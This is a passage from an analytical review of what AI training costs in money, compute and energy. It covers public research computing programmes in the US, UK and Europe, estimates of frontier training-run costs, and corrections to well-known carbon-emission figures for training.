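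The argument is weaker as a forecast. Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total footprint of training would level off and then shrink during the 2020s if everyone adopted these practices. Their main evidence was that machine learning had held steady at 10% to 15% of Google's energy use, measured in one week of April in each of three years. But Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share still meant rising consumption. The prediction also fails if developers use the energy they save to train larger models. And Patterson and colleagues leave out emissions from manufacturing, which they call a bigger climate problem for information technology than running machine learning. This omission especially affects the machine factor, because replacing chips sooner means manufacturing more of them.

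Eight of the ten authors worked at Google, which rents out the kind of chips and data centres that the paper recommends. Google was also one of the few companies that could measure any of this directly.

### Public computers in the United States

Clean power doesn't help a researcher who can't get enough GPU time. Others see this as a supply problem and argue that governments should buy the machines, since companies have and universities mostly haven't. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford figures that put the industry share above 90% in 2025.

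The United States already shares computers in several ways. ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), grants time on research supercomputers. Small requests get quick approval, and large ones go through competitive review. Allen and Taufer say it has served more than 2,000 institutions, but the award that pays for it ends in 2027. The Department of Energy has a separate scheme for very large projects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) reports that 75 projects share 60% of the available time on the department's leading machines this year, though the projects cover computational science in general.

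The programme aimed at AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. NSF reports more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

The hardware behind the pilot is modest. The federally supported machines listed in slides from the NAIRR Pilot include 400 A100s and 400 of the weaker A40s at one centre, 64 A100s at Purdue University and 48 in Texas. Companies also donate computing time. Voltage Park, a cloud provider, pledged a million hours on H100s (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025), worth about $3 million at the rental price used earlier. Companies can also stop donating, and the slides mark the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause".

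In September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it and will receive $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will run a national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide the computers. GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, says the award excludes both research and the purchase of infrastructure, so the centre will not buy computers itself.

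The sum is about a sixth of the rent for the single frontier-scale run in the earlier example. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs. According to its call for proposals, it expects to make about ten awards, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. A hub that spent a $12 million award entirely on renting H100s at $2.95 an hour could keep about 93 of them running for five years.

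These amounts are tiny compared with company budgets, but that may be the wrong comparison, because the usefulness of public computing on this scale depends on what researchers need to train. The million hours from Voltage Park equal 1.4% of the frontier-scale run, but they are enough to train the small 84-hour model nearly 12,000 times.

### Who gets the time

Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the American category for the most research-intensive institutions) made up about 71% of users of the shared national machines and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These figures describe the system before NAIRR. They also come without a baseline for judging whether that use is disproportionate, and R1 universities employ a large share of the people who would want a supercomputer.

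The two percentages are close, however, so an average R1 user got only about a fifth more time than an average user from elsewhere. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from who uses the machines at all, and buying more chips won't necessarily change that.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes some of the obstacles to using national computing resources. Many AI researchers don't know what resources exist or feel uncomfortable competing for them, and smaller institutions often have nobody to coach them. Applications must describe the planned work and its expected results, which is hard to do for exploratory experiments. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, so it is risky to depend on a machine that might have a queue in the week before a deadline.

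Many groups buy their own GPUs and leave graduate students to maintain them. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that AI researchers often prefer to buy their own hardware, which is less powerful than the shared machines and then sits partly idle. Some of the shortage is therefore of GPUs that people can use when and how they want, rather than of GPUs overall.

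### The UK, Europe and the length of the queue

The UK has gone further than the United States in building machines for AI. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, in place of Dawn. Isambard-AI had about 5,448 NVIDIA chips when it opened in July 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. If those chips ran at the speed assumed earlier for the H100, the frontier-scale run would take all of them about a year and a half.

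Few users want anything like that. Under the terms in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a newcomer can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for over a hundred runs of the 84-hour model. The hours must be used within three months and come with no money. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered scientists blocks of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours.

An evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics came out in November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports its main findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because people who had received free computing time were judging whether it had been useful, and their answers don't show what they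 would have done without it.

The evaluation found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied, but that demand was starting to reach the system's limits. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

Salmon also covers a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that UK demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, with national programmes meeting about 15% of demand today. I doubt these numbers are consistent. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours would occupy about 565,000 H100s all year, roughly a hundred times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. Either the 15% measures something other than GPU-hours, such as survey answers, or the total is far too high.

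In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, which is growth of about 82% a year over five years. At its recent pace, frontier training compute grows twentyfold in less than two years. The plan will make far more research possible in British universities, but it won't let them keep up with the leading companies.

The European Union takes a similar approach through EuroHPC, a joint body in which the EU and participating countries share the cost of supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. Researchers apply for time, as they do in the UK. Sharing the cost matters most for countries that could not justify buying a large machine alone.

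The clearest evidence that adding computers can ease a shortage comes from Canada. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) granted 43% of the CPU time that researchers requested in 2024. A year later, capacity had tripled, requests had risen by only about 10%, and the share granted had reached 84%. However, most neural networks train on GPUs, and demand for those may behave quite differently.

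In Australia, by contrast, AI research is adding to the load on already overstretched supercomputers and driving academics to private facilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). Requests for GPU time in one scheme came to 1.4 times capacity, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

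Another objection comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, which warns that public computing can subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. A government that buys thousands of NVIDIA chips strengthens NVIDIA, and start-ups that train on a public machine may keep the results to themselves. The institute suggests attaching conditions to access. One condition could be a requirement to publish the resulting models, which would combine public computing with the remaining remedy, open models.

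### What open models spare researchers

People who start from a published model can avoid the cost of training their own. At the speed and price assumed earlier, the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 6.8 million GPU-hours and cost $20 million in rent, which is more than most universities could spend on a training run.

Gil and Jha list six typical kinds of work on generative AI, and only one of them is training a large model. In the other five, researchers analyse an existing model, fine-tune or compress it, probe it with questions, combine it with structured knowledge, or use it to direct software agents.

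Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new examples, and it can take very little compute. Fine-tuning the small model from the earlier example on 20 million tokens would take a thousandth of its original training time, or about five minutes on one chip.

Some of this work requires an open model. Commercial developers often sell access to a model through an interface that accepts and returns text. Gil and Jha point out that researchers can't access the model itself, which limits the research that such a service can support. For instance, they can't inspect the parameters or check how changing one layer alters the output, both of which are possible with open-weight models.

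The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code, and often copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use the data to check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training text. They can use the saved copies to see when the model acquired an ability, or to resume training from a point partway through.

Even so, a download doesn't remove every hardware barrier. Just loading V4-Pro would fill ten H100s, so a group with one GPU has to work with much smaller models. Researchers also inherit the developer's choices. The University of Bristol mentions language models built on Isambard-AI to support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, evidently because the available models were not considered good enough.

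Open models help least with research on training itself. To find out whether a new optimiser trains a network faster than AdamW, researchers have to train one network with each and compare them. The same goes for a new architecture or a different mix of training data. Gil and Jha's list for machine learning in general includes these, with algorithmic and architectural novelty at the top. A published model can serve as a baseline only if its developer used the same data and a similar budget, which is rare.

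Compute-efficient deep learning is one of the fields whose needs open models can't meet, so people who want to make training cheaper must first be able to afford many training runs. They need either their own GPUs or a shared computer, and in that sense the case for better algorithms depends partly on the case for publicly supplied computing.

### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate opposes efficient algorithms, clean power or shared computers. The disagreement is over which of them deserves the next dollar or the next year of work, and it comes down to a handful of questions of fact:

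- What do the leading companies actually spend on training, and how much of it goes on final training runs that a better algorithm would shorten?
- How much energy and carbon does training use, and how much of that would remain on clean power?
- How much computing power do researchers outside those companies have?
- Does having less of it stop them from doing good work, or does it mainly steer them towards other work?
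- How much compute have better algorithms saved, and do the savings reach small budgets or only the largest?
- Do published speedups survive a comparison with a well-tuned baseline?
- When training gets cheaper, do developers use less compute or train larger models?

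## What training costs the leading AI companies

No leading AI company publishes what it pays for its training runs, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed ones. Its main method estimates what each run would cost a company that owns the chips.

### What a run costs the owner of the chips

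Cottier and colleagues selected 45 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the ten largest by training compute at the time. For each model, they estimated the chip-hours of the final training run and the price of the hardware, using 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of chip.

The hardware is still useful after the run, so charging its full price to one model would overstate the cost. They charge only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that this value falls as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after a year. The formula is:

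hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

If an H100 costs $25,000, the paper's multipliers for the rest of the server (1.64) and for the network (1.23) bring the total to about $50,400. This hardware depreciates at a yearly rate of 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32. If the developer bought it a year before the run, it is worth $36,500 at the start and, with 8,760 hours in a year, loses about $1.34 an hour. Electricity adds about eight cents an hour. The hourly total is close to half of the $2.95 rent assumed earlier, and at that rate the frontier-scale run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million.

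On this method, the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A revised version of the paper, with 41 models, gives the same rate. The method's weak point is that Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's TPU chips, which Google has never sold. Without the models trained on TPUs, the growth rate rises to 2.9 times a year. Growth has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

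The estimated growth rate of training costs is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. The most expensive run in the data is GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Estimates can differ even more depending on what they include. Cottier and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, while Bartoldson and colleagues quote about $35 million for repeating its experiments.

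### Where the money goes

On average, AI chips account for 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. Halving electricity use would therefore cut the cost of a run by less than 5%. This weakens the argument that companies will save energy because they pay for it, although a shortage of grid power may be a stronger incentive than the bill.

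Cheaper hardware has much more to offer. Gemini Ultra used more training compute than GPT-4 but cost less, partly because Google has its own chips made and avoids the high markup on GPUs. (The chips were also about two years old by then, so they had already lost more than half their value.)

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff pay as well as the final training run. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are uncertain because they combine lists of contributors, 25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, with assumptions about how much of their time these people spent on the model and what they earned. But even if staff account for only roughly a third of the total, that limits what an efficient algorithm can save, since salaries don't fall when training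 takes fewer FLOP and developing the algorithm also takes staff time.

Depreciation is the right measure for a company that will use its chips for years, but it understates the capital a newcomer needs. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, the 105 megawatts of capacity that the frontier-scale run would draw would cost about $4 billion to build and equip, compared with the $100 million that the run costs its owner.

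### Estimates for 2026

If the cost of the most expensive training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it will reach roughly $1 billion at the start of 2027, as the paper forecasts. At a factor of 3.5 a year, it would reach $4.7 billion. Some people in the industry expected such costs sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

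The best evidence against such high figures now comes from Amodei's own company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes compute from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

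At the prices used earlier, most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore cost less than $207 million to train, perhaps much less, even at market rent. That is far below the trend for the most expensive training run.

However, Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models, not a figure for any particular one. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, points out in the same discussion that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed that limit. For one of them he uses a working figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $620 million in rented compute.

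Nesov also revised his estimate for the mid-sized Opus models, and the revision shows why using fewer FLOP doesn't always reduce the bill proportionally. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an eight-bit number format, and now guesses about a quarter of that in a 16-bit format. Because chips process the 16-bit format at half the speed, his hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

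The price per chip-hour is uncertain too. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that rents short-term may therefore pay more than the owner's price that Cottier and colleagues calculate. Even so, a cost in the hundreds of millions fits what is known about Anthropic's largest runs better than $4.7 billion does. OpenAI and Google may have spent more on theirs.

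### What the final training run leaves out

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter. Renting the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about 2% of that. Much of the rest pays for running finished models for customers, but a large part of any AI company's compute goes to research that isn't counted in the cost of a final training run.

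Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured that share for three companies. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they used the research compute spending that the companies disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released over a matching period that starts one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

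| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies spent the remaining 77% to 90% on running experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before committing to a large run, and developing models they never released.

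The shares for the two Chinese companies depend on several guesses. To convert FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most of the training and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from other companies, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

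These errors are unlikely to turn a minority into a majority. But these are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run. The ratios in the table are higher, at 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI. If the models they studied had similar ratios, their $90 million estimate of the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 is too low, and staff accounted for a smaller share of the total cost than they calculated.

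The best-known low training cost, $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, covers only the final run. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each. That cost is plausible for the final run. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that would take 2.3 million GPU-hours.

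DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. If its final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies in the table, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough, because those shares describe a year's work on several models, and it leaves out salaries. The $5.6 million covers one run, so it is fairer to compare it with the $480 million for OpenAI's final runs than with the $5 billion for OpenAI's year of research, although the $480 million also covers more than one model.

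A method that halved the cost of final training runs, and did nothing else, would have saved OpenAI about 5% of its research compute in 2024. The saving would be larger if the method also worked in small experiments, since many of these are training runs. The method wouldn't directly reduce the cost of artificial training data, because finished models generate that data. None of the three companies has said how its research spending is divided among these uses, so outsiders can't calculate the full saving.

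If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, published methods have a second kind of value, because competitors who read them can avoid much of that cost. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### How the old extrapolations turned out

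Two forecasts from the early 2020s did much to make training costs look unsustainable, and the years they were made for have now arrived. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) projected that the largest training run of 2026 would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Their projection, which Bartoldson and colleagues quote in their survey, extended a trend that OpenAI had measured for 2012 to 2018, when the compute used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months.

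The trendline implied that one model would cost about $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Even a $3 billion run, several times what the evidence for Anthropic suggests, would cost one ten-thousandth of that. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI, for chips and data centres, at close to $1 trillion, about a thirtieth of the projected cost of that one model.

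The other forecast is for image recognition on ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues calculated in 2020 that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, cost around $100 billion and emit 10¹⁰ pounds (4.5 million tonnes) of CO2. In a 2021 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, they wrote that past progress suggested the error rate would reach 5% by 2025.

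Nobody has spent the projected $100 billion on training an image classifier. That sum is two and a half times what Anthropic currently spends on all its computing in a year. The forecast hasn't had a fair test, because the largest budgets went to language models, but the price per operation it assumed is already out of date. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10²⁸ FLOP would now cost about $21 billion, a fifth of the projected sum.

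The calculation was also very uncertain, because it depended on the choice of curve. Thompson and colleagues fitted two curves to the ImageNet results, one in which compute grows as a power of performance and one in which it grows exponentially, and both fitted about equally well. The first puts the cost of reaching a 5% error rate at $10¹¹ and the second at $10¹⁹, which is 100 million times as much. For a 1% error rate, the estimates are $10²⁰ and $10¹¹².

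Neither forecast was expected to come true, so it would be unfair to count either as a failed prediction. Thompson and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to reach the compute their targets implied, since the cost would be prohibitive. They used the figures to argue that deep learning had to become much more efficient or stop improving. Lohn and Musser likewise presented their trendline as evidence that compute could not keep growing at its old rate for more than a few years, and they correctly suspected that a slowdown had already begun.

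### What broke the trends

Slower growth in compute explains the largest part of the change. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the compute used in cutting-edge systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, a rate that would have multiplied it by a million over six more years. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which multiplies it by about 16,000 over six years, or one sixty-fourth as much. Growth may have been slower still, because Epoch AI's trend relies partly on outside estimates of the kind Kaplan calls too high.

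Chips have also become cheaper. At the rate Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, a dollar buys 38% more performance each year, or about seven times as much after six years. Slower growth and cheaper chips together make the largest run about 440 times less expensive than it would have been with tenfold growth at 2020 prices. The rest of Lohn and Musser's gap comes largely from the years before 2020, when the largest models were already falling behind the old trend.

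Better algorithms let developers improve their models without following the old compute trend, though they don't change the price of an operation. The think tank CNAS estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years.

Part of the recent improvement came from changes in how developers use compute. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. The three had nearly identical loss after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes such gains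 to large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but these gains didn't require the much larger pretraining runs that the old trend implied.

The cost of training therefore forced a change of course, as Thompson, Lohn and Musser expected, but it has not stopped progress or kept companies from committing enormous sums. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. In the filing that gives this figure, the company also warned investors that it may take on such obligations based on revenue that it expects but does not receive.

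The supply of chips may become a tighter limit than money. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training compute can grow fivefold a year only while the leading companies take a growing share of the world's chips or devote a larger share of their own to each run. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they have room to expand for a while. Once they have taken most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, and any faster progress will have to come from better algorithms.

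## How much energy and carbon training uses

The best-known estimate of training emissions is 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated it in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* for the architecture search that produced Google's Evolved Transformer, but the search actually emitted about 3.2 tonnes.

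### The five-car estimate

Strubell and colleagues trained several language models on their own GPUs for up to a day and recorded the power draw. They multiplied the power draw by the developers' published training times, added 58% for cooling and power delivery, and converted the electricity to CO2e using the average emissions rate of the American grid. They estimated that training the large version of the original transformer once emitted only 192 pounds of CO2e.

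Google's researchers reported 979 million training steps for the architecture search. Strubell and colleagues assumed each step took as long as a step of the large transformer on eight P100 chips, and so estimated that the whole search would take 274,120 hours on an eight-chip server.

The real steps were much smaller. Patterson and colleagues, including the people who had run the search, explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search compared designs on a smaller transformer, with batches an eighth of the size. Each step therefore needed one chip instead of eight and took less than half as long. The search also ran on Google's TPUv2 chips in an efficient data centre in Georgia.

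| Factor | Strubell's assumption | Actual search | Reduction | Emissions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Large transformer | Base transformer | 2.3 times | 122 t |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times | 15.2 t |
| Chip | P100 | TPUv2 | 3.3 times | 4.6 t |
| Data centre overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.4 times | 3.2 t |

The carbon intensity of the grid hardly matters here, because Georgia's was close to the national average.

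Strubell and colleagues made only two mistakes about the search itself, in the network and the batch size they assumed. They were estimating its emissions on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, and correcting those mistakes gives 15.2 tonnes, about a quarter of one car's lifetime emissions. That may be too low, because they assumed each P100 drew 189 watts, while Google measured 296 watts with everything in the rack included. Using Google's figure would raise the estimate to about 24 tonnes.

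Better disclosure could have prevented most of the error. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would take 32,623 chip-hours on a TPUv2, almost exactly the time Google used, but they left the emissions for that chip blank because Google hadn't published its power draw. The details of the smaller transformer were public but scattered over several sections of the original paper. Many newspapers then compounded the error by reporting the emissions from the search as the emissions from training one model.

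Such calculations are still easy to get wrong. *Primer* (2021) applies the corrected method to a later architecture search at Google and reports 2.06 tonnes. It also reports 29.26 tonnes for two large training runs, but the inputs listed beside that figure multiply to 2.9, so a decimal point is misplaced in either the total or an input.

The original warning is better supported than the number. Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs from their own project to develop a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over six months, the project took 4,789 training jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times the GPU-hours needed to train the model once. That ratio can't apply to frontier models, since nobody can afford 2,000 frontier runs, but it comes from records and shows how much computation a figure for the final run can leave out.

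Emissions from final training runs have also exceeded the mistaken estimate of 284 tonnes. Training GPT-3 in 2020 used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice that estimate, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. OpenAI measured the chips' power draw and supplied the data centre's overhead, but the carbon intensity is an assumption, again the American average.

### What recent models emit

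Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of one developer's emissions in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They studied the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory where several of them work. The largest model has 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

| Source of impact | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
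|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 913 MWh | 312 t | 1,921 m³ |
| Development runs | 459 MWh | 159 t | 843 m³ |
| Chip manufacture | not estimated | 22 t | 5 m³ |
| Total | 1,372 MWh | 493 t | 2,769 m³ |

Morrison and colleagues based their electricity figures on GPU power, which they logged several times a second on one server in each run and scaled up to all the servers. They left out the CPUs, memory and network, so the true consumption is higher. They took the overhead from the data centres' operators, and the carbon intensity from a utility in Texas and the state average for Iowa.

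The water figures are inferred. Those in the first two rows cover only the water that power stations evaporate, calculated from published averages, because both data centres were assumed to use no water for cooling. The 13-billion-parameter model used about one and a half times as much electricity as the 7-billion-parameter model but more than four times as much water, mainly because generating electricity takes more water in Iowa than in Texas.

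The estimate of manufacturing emissions is the weakest, because NVIDIA publishes no figures for them. Morrison and colleagues took a figure of 3,700 kg per eight-GPU server from a study of an earlier model, BLOOM, and spread it over four years of use, which gives 13 grams per GPU-hour.

The 813 development runs emitted half as much carbon as the final runs. Final runs therefore used two thirds of the electricity, or 60% if six unreleased experimental models count as development. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took at most 23% of research spending. Some of the difference may be because not all of the companies' spending goes on training runs.

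Commercial developers disclose much less. Morrison and colleagues quote Meta's figure of 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B and Google's figure of 131 tonnes for two small Gemma models together. Training Meta's model, which has 8 billion parameters, emitted eight times as much as training the OLMo model with 7 billion (52 tonnes). Meta used about 15 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, which explains roughly half of that ratio. Meta also assumed that its chips drew full power throughout, whereas Morrison and colleagues measured the power drawn. Neither company's figure includes emissions from developing the models. Developers of closed models usually publish no figures.

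Outsiders have to infer the emissions of the largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates 5,184 tonnes for GPT-4, 8,930 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 72,816 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The Grok 4 estimate is about 250 times the mistaken estimate of 2019.

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training emissions at 154,000 tonnes of CO2e, more than twice Stanford HAI's total. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, estimated from xAI's often vague public statements. It multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 for the rest of the hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power delivery, and 0.75 because chips rarely draw full power, which gives about 310 GWh. Since gas turbines appear to have supplied most of the power, Epoch AI applies an intensity of 0.49 kg of CO2e per kWh. None of these inputs comes from metered data. Stanford HAI's lower total would require either about half as much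 electricity or power much cleaner than gas.

Stanford HAI's estimate of the emissions from training DeepSeek-V3, 597 tonnes, also looks too low. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours. At 1.05 kWh per GPU-hour and 0.4 kg emitted per kWh, the values used for the frontier-scale run, emissions would be nearly 1,200 tonnes. They could be higher still, because China's grid relies heavily on coal.

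Grok 4 probably isn't typical of frontier models. Kaplan stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put each of those below 29,500 tonnes on the same assumptions. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated the impacts of models in Epoch AI's database over the last decade and found exponential growth, even after allowing for cleaner electricity and more efficient chips. So far, this growth runs against Patterson and colleagues' conditional forecast that the footprint would shrink.

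Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) attributes 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water to its model Mistral Large 2 as of January 2025, after 18 months of use. These totals come from a life-cycle analysis, so they include server manufacture and the electricity used by every component, not just the GPUs. They aren't comparable with the figures for final training runs, and the published text doesn't divide them between training and use.

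Two outside consultancies reviewed the analysis, and Carbone 4, the consultancy that helped carry it out, says it draws on real operating data. The manufacturing part is again approximate, because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what goes into making a GPU, but Carbone 4 still considers hardware a significant share of the footprint.

### Training's share of AI electricity

Even the largest training run uses little electricity compared with data centres as a whole. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 0.31 TWh, or 0.06% of the 2025 total.

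Most data centre electricity still goes to computing other than AI. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI systems, including their cooling and networks, accounted for a fifth of data centre power demand by the end of 2024, or about 9,400 of 47,000 megawatts. AI's share is growing, and the IEA found that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that data centres produced about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year when the IEA assessed them in 2025, compared with 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Training is therefore a very small part of the climate problem today, and the environmental case for more efficient training depends mostly on how fast its energy use grows.

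Patterson and colleagues found that running finished models took about three fifths of the electricity Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and training of all kinds took about two fifths. This is the most direct evidence of how AI's electricity use is split between training, experiments and serving users, as no public meter readings give that split for the whole industry.

Other sources attribute a larger share to inference (running finished models). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports that in 2019 NVIDIA claimed inference was 80% to 90% of the machine-learning workload, and Amazon claimed it was 90% of demand in the cloud. Both companies sold chips or services for inference, and their figures measure workload and demand rather than electricity. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA's more recent conclusion that the balance "has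 already shifted decisively from training to inference", but gives no percentages for it.

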